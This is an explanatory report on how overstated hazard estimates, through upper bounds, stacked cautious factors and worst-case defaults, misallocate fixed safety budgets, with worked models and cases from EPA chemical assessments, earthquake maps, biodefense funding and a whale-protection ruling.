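# How overstated hazard assessments misdirect safety spending, and how to detect them

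## What a hazard assessment says and when it is overstated

A hazard assessment estimates how likely a harmful event is, how severe it would be, or both. Seismologists make them for earthquakes, toxicologists for chemicals, and now forecasters for artificial intelligence. Governments, insurers and foundations use these estimates to decide how much to spend on safety and where, so an estimate that is too high for one danger can draw money away from a larger one. People who argue over whether an estimate is too high often use the same words for different quantities, so this section begins by defining the terms.

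### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a flood that threatens a house beside a river. Exposure is whatever the flood could reach, here the house and the people in it. Vulnerability is how badly they would fare in a flood. A house with its boiler in the basement is more vulnerable than one with its boiler upstairs. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its size, and it depends on the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, has much the same definitions.

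Places with the same hazard can face very different risks. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in its *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps*, describes two towns on the same fault, one with buildings that can withstand shaking and one without. Only the second town is in much danger, and it can reduce that danger by strengthening its buildings. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in *Your Earthquake Risk*, expresses risk as "Hazard + Exposure + Vulnerability". The factors behave more like a product, because an earthquake under an empty desert threatens nobody, whereas a sum would still be above zero.

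Fields define "hazard" differently, which causes trouble when someone compares their documents. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* (1989) excludes probability from the term, so an area that suffers a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as one that suffers it once in 20, at a tenth of the risk. Seismologists include probability. *Take 2*, from IRIS, a consortium of seismology institutions, defines seismic hazard as the probability of ground shaking. An earthquake "hazard map" therefore already shows probabilities, though it leaves out buildings and people.

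### Return periods

Assessors of floods and earthquakes often state probability as a return period, the average time between events of a given size. Many US earthquake maps show the level of shaking that a site has a 2% chance of exceeding within 50 years. If *p* is the chance of exceeding that level in any one year, the chance of getting through 50 years without such shaking is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.98 gives a *p* of about 0.000404, and the return period is 1 ÷ *p*, or about 2,475 years. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Return Periods* gives an approximation that needs no logarithms, in which the return period is the number of years divided by *r*(1 + 0.5*r*), where *r* is the probability over the whole period. For 2% in 50 years, that is 50 ÷ 0.0202, again about 2,475 years. For 10% in 50 years, it is roughly 475 years.

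A return period is the average time between events of a given size. According to USGS's *Floods*, a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, including the year after the last one. Richard Vogel, a hydrologist at Tufts University, argues in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that the phrase gives many people a false sense of security. If a flood in one year doesn't change the chance of one in the next, the owner of a riverside house has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage.

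Readers can also overestimate the hazard. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Annual Probability of Exceedance* warns against assuming that shaking with a 10% chance in 50 years has a 100% chance in 500. The chance of no such shaking in ten consecutive 50-year periods is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the chance of at least one event in 500 years is 65%.

### Three figures for one risk

Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person per 100,000 and a 10% chance that it causes cancer in 1 per 10,000. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser use this case in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) to distinguish three numbers that an official might reasonably call "the risk".

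| Figure | Risk per 100,000 people | Cases among a million exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1 | 10 |
| Expected value | 1.9 | 19 |
| Upper bound | 10 | 100 |

The expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 10, or about 2 in 100,000. On these assumptions the true number of cases is near 10 or near 100, not 19, but the expected value is still the right figure for comparing this chemical with other dangers because it reflects everything the scientists believe. The most likely value leaves out the one-in-ten chance that the risk is ten times higher, and so understates the risk by almost half. The upper bound, which the true value is very unlikely to exceed, is about five times too high if read as an average.

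Nichols and Zeckhauser report that assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually gave its decision makers a "plausible upper bound" for cancer risk and rarely a range or a most likely estimate. Richard Belzer, in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), adds that the true risk is just as likely to be as low as the lower bound, which may be zero, as it is to be as high as the upper bound. Belzer worked at the White House budget office and criticized the agencies' methods, but EPA's own cancer assessors agreed that the lower bound was usually zero.

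An honest upper bound is not an overstatement if it is labeled as an upper bound, but it becomes one when someone drops the label, multiplies the figure by the population and reports the product as the expected number of deaths.

An expected value depends on the weights someone chooses. If the scientists had put 30% on the higher figure instead of 10%, the expected value would have nearly doubled, to 3.7 in 100,000. Sometimes no one can defend even rough weights. Nichols and Zeckhauser still want scientists to state their subjective probabilities, arguing that policy makers who receive only a wide range must make the scientific judgment themselves. That seems right for most chemicals, but it is harder to accept when the weights come from little more than one person's intuition.

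### What counts as overstated

An assessment is overstated if it puts the risk higher than the evidence available at the time supported, whether or not the event later happens. Suppose an assessor had a gauge record showing no flood in 60 years, and nothing upstream had changed. Putting the riverside house's flood risk at 20% a year would be an overstatement, even if the river flooded the following spring. An assessor who worked carefully from a 15-year record and estimated 1% did not overstate the risk, even if another 40 years of data later lowered the estimate to 0.4%. USGS notes that hydrologists revise the 100-year flood level as records lengthen, so a downward revision alone is not evidence that the earlier figure was careless. By the same standard, an assessment is understated if it puts the risk lower than the evidence supported at the time.

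A decade without a rare event is weak evidence of how likely that event is. If the true chance of a flood is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the true chance is ten times smaller, the probability is about 99%. Someone who initially considered the two annual chances equally likely should, after ten years without a flood, favor the smaller one by only about 52 to 48. For an earthquake with a 2,475-year return period, the probability of a decade without one is 99.6%.

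The more frequent the events an assessment predicts, the more a period without them counts against it. The FAQ on annual probability gives the example of a claim that an event has a 95% chance of occurring within some period. If the claim is true, such events should occur two and a half to three times on average in a period of that length, and if the historical record does not show this, the claim "may not be credible". A correct forecast of a 95% chance within ten years would be followed by a decade without an event only 1 time in 20, so a reader may fairly hold such a decade against the forecaster.

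A hazard assessment can overstate the probability of the event, the severity of the harm, or the share of the harm that spending can prevent. If the house has a 1% chance of flooding each year and a flood would do $40,000 of damage, the expected loss is $400 a year, and a door barrier that stops half the damage is worth $200 a year to the owner. If just one of those three estimates is double the true figure, the barrier is really worth $100 a year. The chance of a flood might be 0.5%, the damage might be $20,000, or the barrier might stop only a quarter of the damage because water also comes up through the drains.

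An owner who checks only the flood map would overlook any risk from the drains. Nichols and Zeckhauser found a comparable fault in air pollution rules. EPA's models predicted outdoor concentrations and in effect assumed that people spent all their time outside, while studies suggested that indoor concentrations fell by less than outdoor ones. The agency could have had the chemical's toxicity right and still overestimated how much the rule would protect people. The National Academies accordingly list the size of the risk and the effectiveness of each remedy as separate questions for decision makers.

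### How a figure becomes spending

Earthquake maps show most clearly how hazard estimates affect spending. USGS updates its national maps every six years as the basis for the earthquake provisions in building codes, and anyone who builds under those codes pays for the strength they require. Insurers use the same maps to set premiums. According to *Earthquake Hazards 101*, a USGS guide, the maps are also used to set retrofit priorities and to plan FEMA assistance funds for education and preparedness, so the estimates affect which places receive public money as well as what private owners must spend.

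Hazard estimates for chemicals often become the basis for legal limits. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a new limit on workers' exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal, it relied on an animal test. According to Belzer, that test predicted low-dose cancer risks ten times greater than those predicted by a high-quality study of exposed people. Employers must pay for ventilation to meet such a limit, whichever study is more accurate, and few will ever see the estimate behind it.

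### Estimating a risk and deciding how cautious to be

*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a 1983 National Academies report to the US government, separated risk assessment, which characterizes a harm and its likely extent, from risk management, which means choosing what to do about it. Management requires value judgments about what risk is acceptable and what cost is reasonable, and an assessment should not make those judgments implicitly.

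People can act cautiously without overstating the probability of harm, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down. The expected loss is $100, so the homeowner pays double, but can do so without believing that the chance of fire is 2 in 1,000. Similarly, they argue that a society that considers death from cancer worse than other deaths can give more weight to preventing it without inflating the estimated number of cases. They doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 scattered deaths, but add that even a reader who disagrees has no reason to raise the estimated probability of the accident.

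Earthquake maps also separate the estimate of a hazard from the choice of how cautious to be. From a single model of faults and shaking, USGS can map the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or the shaking that has a 2% chance. The 2% map shows stronger shaking everywhere because it describes a rarer event. A city that builds to it is being more cautious, but the underlying estimate is the same. USGS's *What is seismic hazard?* advises ordinary readers to choose the probability level by "how anxious one is to avoid earthquake shaking". A critic who calls the 2% map exaggerated because nobody alive has felt such shaking is mistaking a choice about safety for a forecast.

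Caution built into an estimate is harder to deal with, as a dispute over whales and lobster traps showed. The US National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge whether the lobster fishery was likely to jeopardize the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained. It chose worst-case values where data were uncertain, and acknowledged that its projections "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population". The agency expected its gear rules to cost lobstermen $50 to $90 million over six years. They sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them in June 2023. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Judge Ginsburg held that the Endangered Species Act requires a judgment of what is likely. He wrote that when Congress wants caution, it says so, as in the Clean Air Act's requirement of "an adequate margin of safety".

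The court objected that nobody could tell what the agency would have estimated without its presumption in favor of the whale. A decision maker who receives such an estimate cannot remove the caution already in it, or notice that they are about to add more. The court did not find that the whales were safer than the agency believed. The agency had estimated that the lobster and crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, while observers had traced two deaths in nine years to US fishing gear. But most whale deaths probably go unseen, and Ginsburg allowed that the gaps in detection might skew the estimate in either direction.

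In May 2025 the White House cited the whale case in an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, federal agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The order does not similarly limit overly optimistic assumptions, but it does require agencies to be open about how likely a scenario is, whether the scenario is optimistic or pessimistic.

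No procedure completely separates estimating a hazard from deciding how cautious to be about it. The National Academies acknowledged in 1983 that assessors must often choose among several scientifically plausible options, and their attitudes to danger can unintentionally influence these choices. The practical remedy is to ask whether the assessor made each choice because it was the most accurate or because it was the most cautious.

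### The order of the checks

Before money is spent on the basis of a hazard assessment, a reviewer should first estimate what an overstatement would cost under a fixed budget, since that determines how much checking is worthwhile. The next checks are whether cautious assumptions have multiplied within the estimate and whether it fits past events. If the figure is official, the reviewer should find out how officials chose it, as the history of Japan's Nankai Trough earthquake forecast illustrates, and who would lose if it were lowered. The reviewer should then compare the remedy with its cost and with other uses of the money. Before calling the figure overstated, the reviewer must also rule out that precautions averted the disaster or that it is still to come. The same checks apply to probabilities of catastrophe from AI, to claims about particular AI dangers, and to the funding based on both.

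## What an overstatement costs when the budget is fixed

Suppose substance A causes twice as many cancers as substance B, and an agency overstates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. If the true risks are 2 for A and 1 for B, the agency reports 4 for A and 10 for B. Officials who trust these figures will control B first, although A does more harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser use this example to show how cautious estimates can make people less safe. The damage is worse if A and B are competing pesticides, because farmers who lose B will use more A.

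If the agency had overstated both risks tenfold, A would still have looked twice as dangerous as B. Overstating every risk by the same factor keeps the ranking but makes every hazard seem to deserve more money, so a government that can raise its total spending will spend too much on safety. If the agency overstates some risks more than others, the ranking can reverse, and officials who see only the final figures cannot tell that it has.

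Upper-bound estimates inflate a hazard more when its size is more uncertain. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, rival estimates in the 1980s of the lives that air bags would save differed by about a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. An agency that always uses the highest estimate will exaggerate the risk from carcinogens far more than the risk from car crashes.

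Even Finkel, who defends cautious estimates, concedes in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that comparing estimates made under a cautious rule could send more money to the lesser risk. His example is a rule that assumes the person most exposed to a waste site lives at its boundary, directly in the path of the contaminated groundwater. That is nearly true at some sites, but at others the nearest neighbor lives hundreds of yards away. He adds, however, that officials would often rank uncertain risks wrongly even with central estimates, so removing the caution would not remove all the errors.

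Overstating some risks more than others does not always change a decision. When EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline in 1985, critics warned that the new fuel would contain more benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed several hundred parts per million to the few parts per billion in ordinary air. Its estimate for lead counted only effects documented near current exposures, and for adults it covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The gap between the two estimates was too wide for this bias to change the decision. EPA attributed fewer than four cancers a year to benzene from service stations, and estimated that the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease.

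### A model with two hazards

A simple model shows how the cost of an overstatement grows with its size. A city divides a budget *B* between floods and fires, spending *x*₁ on floods and *x*₂ on fires. Without protection, floods would cost it *a*₁ a year and fires *a*₂. Each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction *k* of the loss that remains, so early dollars prevent more than later ones. The remaining loss is

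*a*₁ exp(−*kx*₁) + *a*₂ exp(−*kx*₂), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *B*.

The city minimizes its total loss when one more dollar would prevent the same loss from either hazard. If a dollar prevented more loss from floods, moving one there from fires would reduce the total. Because *k* is the same for both, the best split leaves equal losses from floods and fires. That requires *x*₁ = *B*/2 + ln(*a*₁/*a*₂)/(2*k*), and the total remaining loss is 2√(*a*₁*a*₂) exp(−*kB*/2).

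Now suppose the city believes that floods would cost *m* times their true figure. It spends ln(*m*)/(2*k*) more on floods and the same amount less on fires. This divides the remaining flood loss by √*m* and multiplies the remaining fire loss by √*m*. The total is therefore higher than the best attainable by the factor

(√*m* + 1/√*m*)/2.

As long as both hazards still get some money, overstating one of them by a factor of 2 raises the remaining loss by 6%. A factor of 10 raises it by 74%, and a factor of 100 makes it about five times as large.

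The table shows this for a city where floods and fires would each cause a loss of 100 and *kB* is 4. Spending half the budget on either hazard would cut its loss to about 14, and spending the whole budget on it would cut the loss to about 2.

| Overstatement of flood losses | Budget spent on floods | Flood loss left | Fire loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
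| Twofold | 59% | 9.6 | 19.1 | 29 |
| Tenfold | 79% | 4.3 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Hundredfold | 100% | 1.8 | 100 | 102 |

In this city, fire safety gets no money once the overstatement exceeds about 55-fold. Larger overstatements leave the loss at 102, which is 3.8 times the lowest attainable. A hundredfold overstatement could multiply the loss by five only if the budget were bigger.

Small errors do little harm because, near the best split, the last dollar does about as much good spent on either hazard. A twofold overstatement reduces the benefit as much as cutting a perfectly divided budget by 3%, and a tenfold overstatement as much as cutting it by 28%. Settling whether a risk is 1.5 or 2 in 100,000 may therefore cost more than it saves, but a possible tenfold error in a large program justifies a good deal of work.

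Understating a hazard *m* times increases the loss by the same factor as overstating it *m* times, since replacing *m* with 1/*m* leaves that factor unchanged. If the city understates floods tenfold, it gives them 21% of the budget and again has a loss of 47. A reviewer who looks only for exaggeration will miss understatements that do as much harm.

The split of the budget depends only on the ratio of the two estimates, so overstating both by the same factor doesn't change it. The agency overstated substance B five times as much as substance A, which by the formula raises the remaining harm by 34%. With *kB* at 4, A gets 39% of the money when it should get 59%.

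The model is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. It assumes that a dollar is equally effective against both hazards, that returns diminish at a constant rate, that money spent on one hazard does nothing for the other, and that the city follows its estimates exactly. Some real choices are all or nothing. For example, an agency with the staff to regulate only one substance loses nothing from an overstatement unless it changes which substance ranks first, and then the agency loses the whole difference in benefit between regulating the two. The assumption most open to challenge is that the budget is fixed.

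### When the budget is not fixed

A city that can raise taxes can respond to an overstated flood estimate without cutting fire protection. If the original budget was the right size, so that the last dollar spent prevented one dollar of loss, the budget in the example is 54, in the same units as the losses. A city that overstates floods tenfold then spends another 31 on them and prevents 12 of further damage, wasting 19. A city that understates floods tenfold spends nothing on them, which saves 27 but adds 86 of flood damage, for a net cost of 59. With an open budget, understatement is about three times as costly here as overstatement. Whether it is wiser to err on the high side therefore depends partly on whether the city can raise the extra money or must take it from other protection.

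American spending on biological weapons research after the anthrax letters of 2001 is a good test because both sides published figures. In March 2005, more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter that a few potential weapons were taking money from more important diseases, such as tuberculosis. They calculated that grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefense had fallen 41% since 2001, while grants mentioning agents such as anthrax and plague had risen 1,500% (UCSF, 2005).

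The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which awarded many of the grants, replied that the money was new. According to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), its biodefense budget grew from $33 million in 2000 to $1,658 million in 2005. Its other research grew 52%, from $1,744 million to $2,646 million, about the same rate as non-biodefense research across the National Institutes of Health. NIAID also objected that the letter it was answering relied on four review panels when 30 were handling such grants by 2004, and compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter. The shorter period alone would explain a fall of about 13%, so the choice of panels matters more.

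NIAID was defending its own program, but its budget figures make it unlikely that much money was diverted within the institute. They are not evidence of what Congress would otherwise have done with $1.5 billion a year. The institute's other project grants did fall from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which it blamed on rising costs per grant and a flattening budget. Scientists' time was also limited, and NIAID welcomed experienced researchers moving into biodefense.

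Even a budget that later grows can be fixed for months. In 2016 Congress took seven months to approve funds that the president had requested to fight the Zika virus. Meanwhile, the administration found almost $700 million in existing sources, according to KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika*. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* describes an early installment of $589 million, of which $510 million came from money for Ebola. Much of the Ebola money was not yet committed, so the transfers probably reduced protection less than their size suggests. The government also took $44.25 million from state and local funds for general emergency preparedness and restored it after Congress acted, according to the American Hospital Association. None of this implies that officials overstated the threat from Zika.

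Private giving may be more flexible. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used US tax records to study donations after 327 deadly tornadoes. For each death, households in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more in total. Charities in those more distant areas showed no detectable loss. But these donations followed disasters with visible victims, which a forecast doesn't have. Deryugina and Marx also cite a review that found the wider evidence "decidedly mixed", and many laboratory experiments show gifts to one charity reducing gifts to others. A foundation that has already set its grants budget for the year is less able to increase its giving than these households were.

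The money saved by dropping a regulation may never reach another hazard. If an agency drops a rule requiring factory filters, the factory owner keeps the money and has no duty to spend it on smoke alarms. Lisa Heinzerling, a legal scholar, raised a related objection to Tammy Tengs and John Graham's comparison of the cost per life saved of many safety measures. She argued that the reallocation they proposed took money from programs that were not spending any. If the filter rule rests on an overstated risk, it still wastes the factory's money, but a reviewer cannot count lives lost elsewhere without showing where that money would have gone.

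An overstated hazard may also attract no spending at all. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked 4,462 Americans whether they would pay a given amount to remove traces of prescription drugs from drinking water. The average household would pay $157 a year. At the value economists commonly put on preventing a death, that would make sense if the traces killed about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The World Health Organization found no good reason for extra treatment, which would have been expensive, and the EPA did not require it. Public alarm had more effect on the plastic ingredient BPA, which US and Canadian regulators banned from baby bottles, where manufacturers could easily use other plastics.

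Spending on one hazard can also protect against another. In the four years after the September 11 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security gave state and local governments $11.3 billion in preparedness grants, according to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The department directed most of its grants for police, fire and medical crews toward terrorism. But GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities these crews needed were similar for terrorist attacks and for natural or accidental disasters. The exceptions were mostly in preventing attacks, which doesn't protect against disasters such as hurricanes.

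In the model, this kind of overlap limits the harm from misallocating the budget. If half of every dollar spent on either floods or fires also worked against the other, the best split would leave a loss of 10, and spending the entire budget on floods would leave a loss of 15. Without overlap, the same mistake raises the loss from 27 to 102.

### Does risk aversion justify high estimates?

Officials who use the highest estimate of each risk can end up choosing the more dangerous option. Nichols and Zeckhauser show this with two chemicals, in reply to the argument that officials should use the top of a range of estimates because people are risk averse. Chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. An official who goes by the worst case will choose A, even though the chance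 of getting cancer from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the chance from A.

Risk aversion does not help A's case, because either chemical leaves each person with the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer. Someone who dreads cancer more has a stronger reason to pick the lower chance of it. Fire insurance is different because it changes the outcomes, so a homeowner whose house burns down is compensated rather than ruined.

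Finkel objects that a 50% chance of winning a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf. The objection has little force for one person, who either gets cancer or doesn't, but it has more for a whole population. If 100,000 people use A, about 10 a year will develop cancer. If they use B, there is a 95% chance of no cases and a 5% chance of 100. A government might reasonably prefer A to avoid the gamble, even though the expected number of cases from B is only five. That preference, like a dread of large accidents, is no reason to raise the estimate of B's risk.

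People also tend to dislike unknown probabilities, even when the average chance of harm is no worse. Viscusi and colleagues argue that this dislike can mislead governments, because an uncertain option leaves room to learn and change course. Officials could allow such an option, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary. But cancers can take decades to appear, so evidence of harm from a suspected carcinogen might come too late to help many of the people exposed.

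Finkel (1994) offers a better defense of high estimates in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He argues that overestimates waste money while underestimates lead to deaths, and that the public prefers to waste money. He compares the official to a traveler who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. He had earlier calculated that choosing a figure with only a 5% chance of being too low amounts to treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

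The traveler who arrives early only has to wait. But when an agency with a fixed budget overestimates one hazard, it gives people less protection from another, so overestimates and underestimates can both lead to deaths. Finkel's argument works better when the money is new, as the city's open budget showed. Even then, the city should plan on the expected value of its flood losses, since the remaining loss is proportional to *a*₁.

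That average can be surprisingly high. Finkel gives the example of a risk whose typical error is a factor of ten in either direction. Its average is about 14 times its median, which the true risk is equally likely to fall above or below. An estimate with a 90% chance of being too high would be 19 times the median, but only about a third above the average. A reviewer who compared it with the median would greatly exaggerate the overstatement.

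## Finding upward bias inside the estimate

A reviewer who suspects an estimate is too high can start by splitting it into the factors the assessor multiplied together. For the cancer risk from a factory chimney, these might be the amount of a chemical the factory emits, the fraction people breathe in, and the cancer risk per unit breathed. For each factor, the reviewer divides the value the assessor used by the average value the evidence supports. If the errors in the factors are unrelated, multiplying these ratios shows how many times too high the whole estimate is.

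Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that an assessor who uses twice the expected value for each of five independent factors ends up with 32 times the expected risk. In this report, stacked safety margins are cautious values that someone chooses for several factors and then multiplies together. Each value may be defensible alone, so a reviewer who questions them one at a time could approve them all. The check works for any estimate built by multiplication, including multi-step arguments about AI.

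### EPA's cancer assessments in the 1980s

EPA's assessors first estimated emissions, often assuming that plants ran at full capacity, though few did, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser. They also assumed that people would use new dyes for 40 years, but the average dye stayed on the market for less than a third of that time. Early figures were the least reliable. In the late 1970s the agency gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, because of emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones.

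The next step was to estimate exposure. To predict how benzene spread from those plants, EPA used weather data from Pittsburgh where, by its own account, the conditions that maximize ground-level pollution are common. The industry repeated the calculation with local weather for each plant and concluded that EPA's estimates were more than 50% too high on average. The industry had an interest in that result, but local weather is the better data. For the person most at risk, assessors imagined someone who spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

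EPA later published measured averages for some of these quantities. *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* (Belzer, 2012) compared them with the default values assessors commonly used.

| Quantity | Default | Measured average for adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air breathed per day (cubic meters) | 20 | 12.2 to 15.7 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Hours outdoors per day | 24 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
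| Years at one address | 70 | 12 | 5.8 |

An assessor who used all three defaults for an average resident would seem to overstate the exposure by a factor of 38 to 49. But when a family moves away from a factory, another usually moves in. As Finkel notes, assuming lifelong residence may exaggerate one person's exposure and still give the right total for the neighborhood. The ratio of 5.8 therefore isn't an overstatement when estimating the number of cancers, and removing it leaves a factor of about eight at most. Even that is too high, because outdoor pollution also gets into houses.

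The step from exposure to cancer involves the most guesswork. Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 10,000 in a few hundred people or mice, so scientists study much higher doses and extrapolate downward. EPA usually assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. In most other models, risk falls faster than dose, and their low-dose estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times lower. When EPA had data for several doses, it fitted a more flexible curve, but then used the steepest low-dose slope consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that this usually doubled or tripled the estimate.

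Whether there seems to be a problem can depend on the choice of model. Belzer reported in 1991 that when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration ran five models on its cadmium data, two gave a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000 near the proposed limit, and two gave essentially zero. None of the models had better biological support than the others.

If the data came from animals, assessors also had to convert the animal dose into a human one, scaling by either body weight or surface area. Scaling by surface area makes the estimated risk about 13 times higher with mouse data and six times higher with rat data, because surface area increases much less than weight between a rodent and a person. EPA chose surface area, though tests in several species gave little reason to prefer either method. It also counted benign tumors along with malignant ones and relied on the most sensitive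 strain of animal. Relying on the most sensitive strain tends to raise the estimate as more species are tested.

When decision analysts estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, using only two options for each of three factors, their estimates varied by a factor of 35,000. Three 33-fold differences multiplied together would produce about the same range. The lowest estimate used a rat study, scaled to humans by body weight, and a model in which risk falls faster than dose. The highest used a mouse study, scaled by surface area, and a model in which risk is proportional to dose. Scientists could not tell which combination was best, but EPA's standard procedures would have produced an estimate at the top of the range.

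Some cautious choices are better justified. Finkel discusses two hypothetical animal tests that differ by a single tumor. The best-fitting curves give risks that differ 174-fold, while the upper limits differ by only 25%. A reviewer who replaces an upper limit with the best fit may therefore remove a bias but introduce a large random error. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged this problem but thought other statistical methods could solve it without adding bias.

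The same factor-by-factor comparison shows how unequally EPA treated lead and benzene in its 1985 decision on gasoline. For lead, it counted no effects on children below the official danger level, although many studies suggested harm at lower levels. These disputed levels were about half those at which scientists agreed the harm was serious, but for benzene EPA extrapolated more than a thousandfold. It also applied its benzene results, some from Turkish shoemakers, to the entire US population, but did not extend its results on lead in middle-aged white men to anyone else. Nichols and Zeckhauser believe the methods used for carcinogens would have made the lead estimate many times higher. Anyone comparing two hazards should check that the assessors used the same rules for both.

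### Five cautious factors multiplied together

Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, each with a median of 1. Each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, a typical error is a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The 95th percentile of each factor, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding, is then exp(1.645), or about 5.2. An assessor who uses that value for all five factors reports a risk of exp(5 × 1.645), or about 3,730.

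The logarithm of the true risk is the sum of the five logarithms. Their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. The true 95th percentile is exp(1.645 × 2.24), about 40, and the mean is exp(5/2), about 12.

| Figure | Value | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 50% |
| Mean | 12 | 13% |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 5% |
| Five 95th percentiles multiplied | 3,730 | 0.012% |

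The assessor's figure is about 94 times the true 95th percentile and about 300 times the mean. The gap is so large because five independent factors rarely take extreme values together.

Critics of stacked margins can exaggerate too. If an assessor multiplies five factors, each set at a value with a 1-in-20 chance of being too low, the chance that the result is too low is about 1 in 8,500. Multiplying the five chances together gives 1 in 3 million, but Finkel objects that this is the chance that all five values are too low at once. The result can also be too low if one factor is far above its assumed value and the others are below theirs. With three such factors, Finkel calculates, the chance would be 1 in 500.

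An assessor can avoid stacking by simulating the whole distribution. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the five values, and does this 10,000 times. The average result estimates the mean, and the 500th highest estimates the 95th percentile. If officials want a margin of safety, they can choose one openly at the end.

A simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions, especially about whether the errors are correlated. If every pair of logarithms in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the mean would be about 1,800, and the stacked figure would be only twice the mean. Errors are often correlated. Finkel points out that an assessor who overlooks a route of exposure can underestimate both how many people a chemical reaches and how much of it they receive.

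Simulation can also give a higher estimate than the one it replaces. In 1987 EPA lowered its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It relied on an industry model of how mice and people process the chemical, with each of the model's 46 biological quantities set at a best estimate. Two government scientists then varied all 46 within plausible ranges and ran the model 1,000 times. Finkel reports that the 50th highest result was above EPA's original estimate. The lower figure might still have been a good central estimate, but EPA had ignored the uncertainty in the quantities behind it.

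### What the estimate leaves out

Checking each factor against its average catches errors only in the factors the assessor included. Finkel's main reply to the critics is that cancer assessments omit some factors, and that including them would probably raise many estimates.

EPA's assessors assumed that everyone was equally sensitive to a carcinogen. Finkel concluded from a preliminary study of lung and colorectal cancer that about 5% of people might be 25 or more times as susceptible as the typical person, and 1% about 100 times or more. If so, these people would raise the average risk so much that an estimate that was right for the typical person would be more than seven times too low for the population as a whole.

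Assessors also usually considered one chemical at a time and added the risks together. Among asbestos workers who smoked, the cancer rate was more than three times what adding the two risks would predict. Other assessments missed routes of exposure. Someone whose water contains a volatile chemical may take in more of it by breathing shower steam than by drinking the water. Even the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, which critics regard as the most cautious, sometimes underestimates the risk. For vinyl chloride, a cause of human liver cancer, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency one-ninth of that found in tests at low doses.

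These omissions justify adding the missing factors but not keeping the inflated ones. A sevenfold omission and a sevenfold safety margin cancel out only by luck, and the net error will differ from one chemical to the next, which leads agencies to rank hazards wrongly. Finkel himself finds it unsatisfying to reach the right answer through flawed calculations. He worries that reviewers will correct only the errors that make a risk look too high.

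When EPA collected better data on a smelter in Tacoma, Washington, it cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks about fourfold but found that leaks from valves and other equipment were about twice as large as it had thought. Because the leaks were closer to the ground, where people breathe, the two corrections nearly canceled out. A reviewer who looked only at the stacks would have concluded that the risk was far lower.

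### EPA practice now

EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) are still its guidance for staff. Belzer (2012) reported that the guidelines assumed by default that risk is proportional to dose, and that assessors typically used a 95th percentile rather than an average. The agency has since changed who makes such choices. For three decades, a central program called the Integrated Risk Information System produced many of EPA's estimates of chemical toxicity. In April 2026, Deputy Administrator Fotouhi gave that work to the offices that write the rules (*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, 2026).

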